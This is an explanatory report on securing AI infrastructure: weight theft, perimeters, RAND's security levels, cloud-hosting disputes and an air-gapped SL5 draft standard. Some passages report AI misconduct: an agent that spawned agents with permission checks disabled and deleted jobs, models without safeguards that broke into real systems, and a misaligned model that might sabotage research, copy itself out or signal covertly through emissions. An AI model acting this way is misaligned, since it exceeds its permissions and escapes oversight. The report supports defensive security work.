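# Security architecture for widely accessible AI infrastructure

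## What has to be protected and how perimeters protect it

Security architecture is the arrangement of buildings, networks, machines and permissions that determines who can reach the parts of a computer system and what they can do there. AI systems strain the usual arrangements because their value comes from wide use, but they depend on files that anyone with full access could copy in an afternoon. The older way of securing computers is to put valuable machines behind a guarded boundary and let few people through.

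### The parts of an AI system

A modern AI model is a large collection of numbers. In training, a program repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the numbers slightly. The learned numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some will fail during that time, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Training and inference both run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that are built for this kind of arithmetic.

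The most valuable models are general-purpose, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A stolen copy is therefore useful for much more than the product its owner was selling.

A hypothetical laboratory trains and sells such a model, whose weights take up 1,000 GB. It serves the public from ten sites, six of which belong to cloud companies, and its public output totals 800 GB a day. Of its 2,000 staff, 300 work directly with the weights. The weights fit on a single portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in a little over two hours. Each checkpoint is another file at least that large, and one from late in training is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

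The laboratory has other things to protect besides the weights:

- its training data, some of which it bought or gathered privately
- its research methods, meaning the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper than a rival's
- its users' data: the questions, documents and code that customers send, and the answers they get back
- the integrity of the service, which fails if someone secretly alters the weights, the software or the answers
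- the availability of the service, which fails if customers cannot reach the model when they need it.

Most writing on AI security nevertheless starts with the weights, usually citing *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The paper argues that the weights concentrate everything that went into the model: the data, the research and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief gets the model without these expenses. Running it takes only accelerators and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The accelerators were estimated in 2024 to cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The owner's restrictions and monitoring do not apply to the copy.

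The second argument for focusing on weights is that they are easier to defend than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights are bulky, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. Even so, by early 2024, RAND had counted one or two irreversible leaks of models that were then among the strongest in existence, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

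The RAND team limited this argument to theft. It doesn't cover a saboteur who alters the laboratory's weights or a customer who uses the public service to do damage. It also doesn't apply to any model whose developer publishes the weights, since guarding the developer's own copies then doesn't stop others from getting them.

### How a perimeter works

Perimeter security relies on a physical or network boundary and gives people and machines inside it more trust than those outside. A physical perimeter includes a fence, guards, locked doors and a log of visitors. On the network side, a company links its machines into a private network and puts a firewall where that network meets the Internet. *A Network Firewall* (Ranum, 1992) described the firewall as a secure gateway between the two that keeps unwelcome visitors away from the machines on the private side. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi,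 Goel and McWilliams, 2019) explained that in the traditional model, a device gains access to services by connecting to a privileged network. What someone may use therefore depends largely on which network their device is connected to. Employees in the office reach services directly, while those who are travelling or at home use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that makes a distant laptop part of the private network.

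*The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes an early perimeter at AT&T. Two machines stood between the company's internal network and the Internet. The outer machine handled mail, logins and file transfers, held nothing secret, and could connect to only one machine on the company's side, the inner machine. The inner machine would only pass its mail to a short list of approved machines, write to a log for it, and connect callers who had passed an identity test. To test a caller, the inner machine sent a random number. The caller entered the number into a $50 calculator-sized device that encrypted it with the caller's own key, then typed back the result. Cheswick assumed that intruders might one day take over the outer machine completely, and he designed the restricted connection between the two machines to protect the internal network even then.

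Concentrating effort on the gateway made sense because a few specialists could harden two gateway machines far sooner than they could get all the owners of internal machines to secure theirs. Owners often neglected their machines, and a sweep of 1,300 machines inside Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. The burden on staff was also tolerable, because few people needed to get in from outside. According to the Columbia University lecture slides *Firewalls*, around 1994 laptops were rare, companies had few if any Internet links to one another, and people away from the office dialled in by modem to read email.

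AT&T escaped the Internet worm, a self-copying program that spread in 1988, partly by luck. The company's previous gateway resisted the worm because it ran neither of the two programs that the worm exploited. But AT&T also had a second, unguarded link to the outside. Cheswick wrote that the worm missed this link only because few machines at the far end had information about it and their operators shut them down in time.

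### What happens when an intruder gets in

The previous gateway had also left the internal machines untested, producing what Cheswick called "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". This makes lateral movement possible, in which an intruder inside the boundary uses each machine they control to reach the next.

Suppose the invented laboratory relies on its perimeter alone. An attacker emails a false invoice to one of the 1,700 employees who never touch the weights, and the attachment gives the attacker control of that person's laptop, which is already behind the firewall. From there the attacker looks for other machines, finds a server with an old flaw, and copies an administrator's password from its memory. The password opens the storage system where the training program saves its checkpoints. After taking over the laptop, the attacker doesn't have to cross the perimeter again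 until it is time to carry the copy out.

Real intrusions start in equally unimportant places. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. RAND notes that a fix had been available for more than two years.

*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), an early description of Google's move away from perimeters, says that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has "relatively easy access" to the internal network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, goes further and calls lateral movement after a breach "unhindered". That is a little strong, since even in 1990 most of AT&T's internal machines required their own password from callers the gateway had already approved. But relatively easy access is still a serious threat to an organisation whose most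 valuable asset is a file.

### RAND's list of attacks and its five levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched the record of past attacks. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. The team included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public.

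Twelve of the 38 attack vectors exploit software flaws, stolen credentials or weaknesses in the access-control system itself. Three bypass that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the data, such as a forgotten checkpoint. Seven require physical access and range from planting a device to armed break-in and military takeover. Three more involve eavesdropping, reading secrets from a machine's emissions or timing, or crossing an air gap to reach a machine with no outside network connection. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The last eight work through suppliers and people, using tampered equipment, bribery, extortion or a spy who applies for a job.

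A good perimeter helps against break-ins and much of the hacking. It does little about a bribed engineer or a compromised supplier, because the organisation has already let them in, and it does nothing about distillation, which uses answers the laboratory sells. Defending against one group of attacks does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because a single vector can be enough to reach the weights.

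No one can defend equally well against every attacker, so the team also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
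| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and skill but real access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
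| SL5 | Most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attackers' budget grows a millionfold from the top row to the bottom. The definition of security also becomes weaker at SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while at SL5 it only has to be plausible to claim that the system can.

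For each level, the team described a benchmark, a minimum set of measures that a system at that level would probably need. To assign measures to levels, the team asked experts to score how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then added defences against each vector at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors were probably feasible only for OC4 and OC5, so defences against them appear only at SL4 or SL5.

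SL1 is sensible use of commercial products and cloud services. SL2 requires industry best practice everywhere and keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. It does not address insiders, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level, so the invented laboratory would need SL3 to defend against a dishonest employee. SL3 reduces the number of people with access and requires those who still have it to work through software that hinders copying. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. These include an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, and confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read. SL5 adds complete network isolation for weights that are not serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

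These benchmarks rest on expert judgement, which is least reliable at the top of the scale, where the stakes are highest. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The feasibility scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion and are not true averages. They may also be too low, since the most advanced attacks seldom become public.

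The scale has lasted despite this, because it lets a company and a government talk about the same attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study, kept the five attacker classes and built a parallel set of levels for research methods, which can leak in a conversation. According to the study, a company might reasonably aim to protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. RAND's levels are separate from Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), which match safeguards to the risks a model poses.

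### Protection beyond the boundary

RAND's benchmarks keep the guarded building and add defences inside it, including a zero-trust standard that rises from SL1 to SL4. In a zero-trust design, the system authenticates and authorises each request individually, wherever it comes from. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run zero trust alongside a perimeter. Attestation is a signed, hardware-rooted proof of which machine is running which software. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and permits stated actions on it.

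The hypothetical laboratory could make its weights very safe by taking them offline and limiting access to a dozen people, but it would then have no customers and do little research. Its 300 specialists, its cloud companies and the public all need to use the same 1,000 GB of weights in some way, so the problem is how to protect a system that many people must be able to use.

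## Who needs access and where a perimeter stops working

A perimeter suits assets that few people need to access. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), an early public account of why model weights are different, says that nearly all the benefit society gets from weights comes from using them online. Customers' requests have to reach the machines that hold the weights, and researchers need the weights on their own machines to develop new models.

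Other valuable secrets are easier to lock away than model weights. The master keys used to certify websites' identities can stay offline permanently, split into pieces that several people must combine. Cryptocurrency owners can keep their keys in an offline "cold wallet". Special hardware can protect keys that must stay online, but OpenAI noted that it supports only limited operations. Weights are files that someone must decrypt and load before using them.

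A design therefore starts with a list of everyone and everything that has to cross the boundary and what each needs to reach on the other side.

### The access inventory

The invented laboratory's inventory has ten entries. The gateway in the table is the group of machines that receives requests and returns answers.

| Who or what | What they need to reach | What a boundary can do | What it cannot do |
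| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | The gateways at ten sites, which send out 800 GB of answers a day | Keep users off every machine except the gateway | Tell a harmful request from an ordinary one |
| Business customers | The same gateways, through their own programs, often with their own documents attached | Accept only requests that carry a customer's key | Notice that a thief is using the key |
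| 300 specialist staff | Training machines, checkpoints and experiments | Admit only approved laptops and locations | Stop a dishonest specialist, or an intruder using an honest one's account |
| 1,700 other staff | Email, office software and the finished product | Keep them away from the weights, if there is a second boundary inside the first | Help much if all 2,000 staff share one network |
| AI agents | Code, training jobs, test results and sometimes the web | Cut off the web and confine the agent to certain machines | Judge what the agent does with the access it has |
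| Cloud operators | The hardware, power and networks at six sites | Little, since the cloud company runs the outer boundary | Keep out the company that owns the building |
| Maintenance contractors | Failed chips, disks and cables, by hand | Escort and search them, and ban storage devices | Do without them |
| Data-labelling contractors | The model's answers, through another company's platform | Keep them away from the weights | Vet the workers or secure the platform |
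| Outside evaluators | The model, sometimes with safeguards switched off | Confine a test to a sealed environment | Guarantee the seal when the evaluator built it |
| Other data centres in a shared training run | Constant updates to the model, in both directions | Limit the link to named sites and encrypt it | Protect one site from another that an attacker controls |

The public and business customers are by far the largest groups, but a perimeter works fairly well for them because they need to reach only the gateway. Most problems come from people and programs that need access to the systems behind it.

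The laboratory can reduce how much access its own specialists need. In October 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published plans to end standing access to its weights. Employees would get temporary permission after giving a reason and obtaining a colleague's approval, and researchers would get tools that let them work without opening the weights directly. Under rules like these, many of the 300 specialists could run experiments without being able to copy the weights.

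*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from NIST, counts AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a command line, as insiders because they act autonomously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own account, describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the employee or the agents, and the missing jobs were the first sign of trouble. A perimeter would not have prevented this, because the employee, the agents and the jobs were all inside it.

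AI companies pay contractors, who can be numerous and far away, to write and rate answers for training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 50,000 of them used Anthropic's models, and only the vendors that supplied them had vetted them, according to ai.rud.is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's filters against bioweapons questions were off for this group during those months, when it had 133 million exchanges with the models.

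In April 2026 some labelling contractors went further and exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public and which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. The contractors' requests ran through the vendor's systems, not Anthropic's production service. Although Anthropic had lost control of who was using the model, the contractors did not get any weights or customer data.

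Maintenance contractors need less access to the software but more access to the building. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians are constantly in the room with the machines. A traditional perimeter is useful here. OpenAI's 2024 list of measures included round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out.

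Outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities may need a version with its safeguards off. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment accidentally gave them access to the Internet. The laboratory could have the same accident even if its own network had no faults.

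Companies train models across several data centres because one site may not have enough space, power or cooling. This requires links between the sites. Microsoft connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model almost in sync. Guo and Tomlinson warn that linking sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic or secretly relay and alter it. Dedicated cables make this harder, and encryption protects the traffic. Neither helps once an attacker controls one of the sites, because the others accept its updates to the model as genuine. If the laboratory trained its next model across two of its own four sites, an attacker would only need to break into the less secure one.

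### Four zones and three parties

Guo and Tomlinson organise an AI data centre into four zones, which they take from earlier NIST guidance on scientific supercomputers:

- the computing zone, where accelerators train and run models
- the data storage zone, which holds training data, checkpoints and weights
- the access zone, which connects the centre to the outside world
- the management zone, from which administrators configure and monitor everything else.

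A supercomputer's access zone checks the identity of scientists and administrators, then gives them a command line, web portals, file transfer and tools for viewing their results. An AI data centre also needs a gateway for the public. The gateway sends each request to a suitable server, counts tokens, limits how fast a customer may send requests, filters what goes in and out, and often logs both the question and the answer. The AI data centre's access zone also takes in outside data, both for training and as documents that a model looks up while answering a question. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that these extra duties expose the access zone to greater threats.

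The requests are also harder to check. An ordinary web service can test whether a user may open a particular record or call a particular function. A request to a language model is free text, often long, and can ask for almost anything, so such tests catch much less. Someone collecting answers for distillation may send only legitimate questions. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging questions and answers and using AI to screen requests, which means judging users' behaviour after the system has let them in.

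The zones are not nested inside one another. When agents inside the data centre call a model, the gateway they use may sit in the computing zone. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, update and repair the server remotely. The controller works independently of the server's operating system and can change how the machine starts up. The management zone controls it over a separate network, so an intruder on that network can reach a server without passing through the access zone.

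Guo and Tomlinson also describe a three-way "trust dilemma" that arises when a model runs on shared machines. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights from theft and sabotage, and the data centre's operator wants to protect its machines from malicious code that either of the others might bring in. At the laboratory's six cloud sites these are three separate parties, and each has reason to guard against the other two. At its own four sites the laboratory is both owner and operator, so distrust remains only between the laboratory and its customers. Perimeter security assumes that everyone inside the boundary is on the same side, which is not true at the cloud sites.

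The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and staff vetting to other work. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026, and Guo and Tomlinson say that established standards for AI data centre security are lacking. The draft maps where access happens, but its advice on what to do about it is fairly basic.

### The case against a single trusted interior

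The inventory and the zones together suggest an argument that a perimeter cannot protect a widely used model by itself:

1. Weights are useful only when someone loads them onto accelerators.
2. Serving many people takes many copies in many places.
3. Each copy adds people who might get at it and interfaces they might use.
4. A single trusted interior that contains all the copies therefore grows until being inside it is poor evidence that anyone deserves trust.

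Model weights must be loaded to be used, but old checkpoints, retired models and models awaiting release can stay offline. This reduces the number of targets, though a thief who steals a copy in use still gets all of that model's weights. Even a cluster with no Internet connection needs some way in for the people who manage it. For this reason, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred to talk about letting AI systems work while separated from untrusted networks.

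Serving many customers requires many copies of a model, since each group of accelerators can handle only so many requests at once, but the copies could in principle sit in a few very large buildings. Distance is rarely an obstacle, because a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in under a tenth of a second, while a long answer takes many seconds to generate. Companies spread out mainly because they have to take electricity, land and chips wherever they can get them, and because some customers prefer to buy through a particular cloud company or keep their data in a particular country. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* attributes the search for more sites to growing demand, and lists partners in cloud services, chips, energy, construction, finance and operations.

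An owner can also keep a model away from a site it doesn't trust. OpenAI said of its plans to host models in partner countries that some advanced models may present risks incompatible with certain environments. The laboratory could withdraw its best model from the six cloud sites and serve it from its own four. It would then have to protect the model at six fewer sites, but would lose their computing power and any customers who refused to move.

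The claim that each copy adds insiders and interfaces is right about sites and operators, and less so about copies. Fifty servers in one hall share the same technicians and the same management network, so the fifty-first adds little. A new site, especially one with a new owner, adds a good deal. Suppose that a thief has a probability *p* of getting the weights from any given site in a year, and that success at one site doesn't affect the odds at another. Across *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft is

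1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of ten sites has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 9.6%. If one careless site has a 10% chance instead, the total rises to 17.8%, and that site contributes more risk than the other nine combined. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the sites are independent, which real sites are not because they run much of the same software. If one flaw opened either all the sites or none, the total chance would stay at 1% however many sites there were. The number of sites therefore matters most when they differ from one another. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects such differences, and its August 2026 risk report describes an attack surface that grows as new computing power arrives from providers whose security varies.

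A good reply to the whole argument is that a laboratory can serve answers without giving anyone the weights, since customers only send and receive text. It could grow from a million customers to a hundred million without giving anyone else access to the weights, as long as the same staff could run the extra servers. The theft of the API key from the labelling platform fits this pattern.

The reply is right that a large number of customers shouldn't be treated as a large number of insiders. But operators, technicians, researchers and agents still need to reach the machines, and their number does grow with the service. The reply also holds only if the gateway works properly. A flaw in the software that handles requests could give an attacker a foothold on a machine close to the weights, and distillation doesn't require the weights.

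The remaining step in the argument is that a perimeter becomes useless as more people are let inside it. This follows only if there is a single interior where everyone has similar access, and a designer can divide the interior. If the laboratory puts the weights and the few systems that must read them behind an inner boundary, the 1,700 other staff are outside that boundary, and hiring more of them does not weaken it. The argument therefore rules out a flat network like the one in the false-invoice attack, but not smaller and better-placed boundaries.

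Shrinking the interior reduces the threat from insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers but does not remove it. The six cloud sites are also harder to secure, because even a tightly drawn inner boundary there runs on machines the laboratory does not own.

### The dispute over Claude in the cloud

A February 2026 risk report from Anthropic lists its main models as available from the company itself and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. After Microsoft joined the other two in November 2025, critics publicly argued that this arrangement broke Anthropic's own security policy.

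Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the voluntary policy then in force, set out the company's AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For models at ASL-3, Anthropic committed to protecting the weights against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. The commitment did not cover state programmes that targeted Anthropic specifically, around ten other groups with state-like resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

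The critics reasoned that because Claude was sold in many Amazon and Google regions, its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres. They argued that if a senior executive at one of the cloud companies ordered a theft, the company's team could alter the access logs and spend as long as it liked with a machine running Claude, which would probably be enough for a competent team to extract the weights. They added that Anthropic's policy listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered and did not exempt those of its business partners.

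Anthropic's staff replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed such models, including cloud sites. They also said the critics' scenario lay outside the policy, because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders in May 2025. The critics answered that "insiders" naturally meant people who worked for Anthropic, and that an Amazon technician or a Google executive was an outsider with access.

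Anthropic's policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it promised to resist, but the wording left unclear who counted as one. It described a sophisticated insider as someone with access to "systems that process model weights", which could cover a great many people at a cloud company. An Anthropic employee said he had understood it to mean people authorised to access the weights themselves, and he doubted that the partners had thousands of those. On his reading, the exclusion covers far fewer people, but Anthropic would then have promised to resist attacks by a cloud company's technicians, most of whom lack that authorisation.

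Anthropic's reason for the exclusion depends partly on how many people could steal the weights. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that the ASL-3 dangers it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model. It thought those people were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal one, and that the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. One critic estimated that group at 50 to 100 people if it meant only Anthropic's own staff, and at 2,000 to 3,000 if it included people at the data centres. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable for the smaller group but much weaker for the larger one.

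The critics and a defender of the cloud companies also disagreed about whether the companies' own staff could get at customers' data. The defender pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, a server design that gives Amazon's staff no means of reading that data. It has no master account, even for maintenance, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. The critics accepted that nobody could walk up to a server and log in, but they were concerned about specialists who open the machine and attack its hardware. They noted that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to resist such attacks. Both sides may be right, since a design can stop a curious or corrupt technician and still fail against a well-equipped team that has its employer's support.

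Such a theft would be a serious crime and would cause enormous commercial damage if it were discovered. The critic who made the case most fully thought it unlikely, and guessed there was a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He mainly complained that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The company no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, but it commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The February risk report still lists corporate espionage among the threats those protections should stop and excludes insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". It leaves unclear whether a cloud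 company's employees count as insiders. According to ai.rud.is, the August report kept the same scope and included Anthropic's statement that no leading AI developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

For models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping a well-funded team design new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. The advice is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Under its recommendation for models that can automate AI research, companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If such a regime covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the standard would deliberately exclude the scenario the critics described.

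The invented laboratory can avoid this confusion by recording whom it is defending against at each of its six cloud sites. Escorts, logs and a server design like Nitro provide much of the protection it needs against a technician acting alone. If the threat is the cloud company itself, the laboratory needs hardware that keeps the weights unreadable even to the machine's owner, or it must keep its best model off that site.

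## Isolating the most sensitive systems completely

An inner boundary around the weights usually still has a network connection running through it, and software controls what may pass. The strongest kind of perimeter combines an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks, with a building that very few people may enter. This prevents intruders from reaching the machines over the Internet, however good their tools are, but it also prevents customers from doing so.

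Many systems called air-gapped don't meet this description. In a submission to NIST, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, complained that a "virtual" air gap is not an air gap. Its example was a 2011 break-in at the security company RSA, where attackers reached the store of secret numbers behind the company's SecurID login tokens. The isolation that failed in the incidents Anthropic reported in July 2026 depended on correct settings, whereas leaving out a network cable removes a connection that could be misconfigured.

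### The SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, describes how much of an AI laboratory could work behind an air gap. The task force is a non-profit group that brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. It wants leading laboratories to be able to reach RAND's SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

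The assumed attacker is at RAND's OC5 level, with about 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. Each laboratory decides which of its models have abilities that call for this much protection, termed "covered models" in the draft. The protection also extends to research that would help a rival build a similar model, to incoming data, which an attacker could poison, and to the models' answers, which an attacker could use for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned model, one with goals its developers didn't intend, as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself outside the system. They expect many of the same defences to work against it but have not yet written any specifically for it.

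The outer layer of the design is the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can cover several sites, including data centres and city offices, as long as they all meet the standard. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which hold only the covered models and the systems that must read their weights. Those systems are used for training, inference, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and interpretability research, which examines how a model works internally.

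Each weight enclave must fit in a single building. A laboratory may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at the enclave's edge caps how fast data can leave, and any larger transfer has to travel on an encrypted drive.

Only code that the laboratory has tested and signed may run in an enclave. A cryptographic signature lets a machine check that an approved person released the code and that nobody has changed it since. The accelerators check signatures themselves, so an intruder who controls their host server still can't run unapproved code on them. Signed code can still be dangerous, because an attacker might combine permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. To prevent this, the laboratory could fix the order of operations or merge them into larger units and verify each unit as a whole.

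Every machine on the SL5 Network, and every desk with access to it, must be in a Red Zone. Red Zones follow ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' standard for rooms that hold highly classified information. Their walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals. They have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Racks that run covered models also need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This shielding should stop spies from reading signals that leak from the equipment, and stop an advanced model from deliberately varying those signals to send a message.

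The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, along with their references. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If this applies day and night, each Red Zone needs at least nine full-time staff, since keeping two people there takes 336 hours of work a week and most people work about 40. Sensitive operations on the weights also require approval from two people, at least one of whom must be a top-level custodian. The laboratory can enforce this rule by splitting a cryptographic key between them.

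Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this its "Rule of Two". An attacker who finds a flaw in one product, or bribes its manufacturer, still has to get past the other's encryption. Each added encryptor makes the link less reliable, because a secure encryptor cuts the connection when it fails. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to provide backups.

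### What an isolated laboratory gives up

No system on the SL5 Network may be accessible to the public. The draft builds on NIST's catalogue of security controls, which requires organisations to separate their public machines from their internal ones. Thiergart and colleagues mark this requirement as not applicable because the network has no public machines. If the invented laboratory moved all its systems onto such a network, its public output would fall from 800 GB a day to zero.

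Researchers also can no longer code interactively on machines that hold the weights. Much AI research consists of loading a model, trying a few lines of code on it, looking at the result and trying again. In a weight enclave, someone has to test and sign each change first, so a cycle that used to take a minute might take hours. To limit the slowdown, the draft allows less thoroughly reviewed code to run elsewhere on the SL5 Network, on confined machines with few privileges. A covered model can design an experiment to run on those machines, as long as the experiment doesn't need the covered model's own weights.

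Isolation may make training across sites impossible. Linked sites constantly exchange updates that, if uncompressed, contain about one number for each weight. Each update would be roughly as large as the weights themselves, far too large for a link designed to stop the weights from leaving. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the sites could use a kind of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) where they work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives. Otherwise the laboratory would have to train its next model in one building.

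The draft's personnel rules conflict with its research plans. Every terminal is in a Red Zone, where anyone below the highest sensitivity level needs a continuous escort, and that level is for the custodians of the weights. If most of the laboratory's 300 specialists worked on the SL5 Network, the laboratory would have to clear nearly all of them to that level or employ a great many escorts. The draft doesn't specify how many people one escort may watch.

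Thiergart and colleagues accept these losses partly because they have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. They expect the value of the best models at that stage to come increasingly from research inside the laboratory, more than from serving customers, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. A model used only by its developer doesn't need a public connection, but a company that pays for its chips by serving customers will also have models that it can't isolate this way.

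### Vetting, hostile data and long links

The draft lists three open questions that could change the architecture. The first is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough against this attacker. The law limits which sources a company may use, and Thiergart and colleagues think it might need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. The other two are how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and how much staff monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois law. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, described US clearances as too slow for the industry, which depends heavily on technical staff who are not US citizens.

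Others want the government to do more. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes that federal agencies develop a screening process for AI staff. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which the nuclear industry's regulator offers a precedent. The draft currently relies instead on the laboratory's own security chief to certify its Red Zones. This is a fairly weak substitute, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such a certificate gives any meaningful assurance.

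Hostile data is harder to deal with because an air gap doesn't keep it out. An isolated laboratory still needs new training data, code and documents, and someone has to bring them in. Training data could give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only later, and a code file could include text meant to mislead the model that reviews it. Under the draft, everything from outside waits in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The requirement therefore depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

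It remains unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series. The answer will determine whether sites can ever train together over a network, and it affects how much protection the air gap gives. A network that joins a remote data centre to an office in San Francisco may have no connection to the Internet, but its cables cross long distances that the laboratory can't guard. Laboratories have a practical reason to include such offices because, as Thiergart pointed out, leading engineers don't want to move to the desert to be near the machines.

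### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) has a narrower scope, proposing special-purpose buildings that run finished models at SL5 and do no training. This removes many of the draft standard's difficulties, since nobody needs to write experimental code beside the weights or send large updates between sites.

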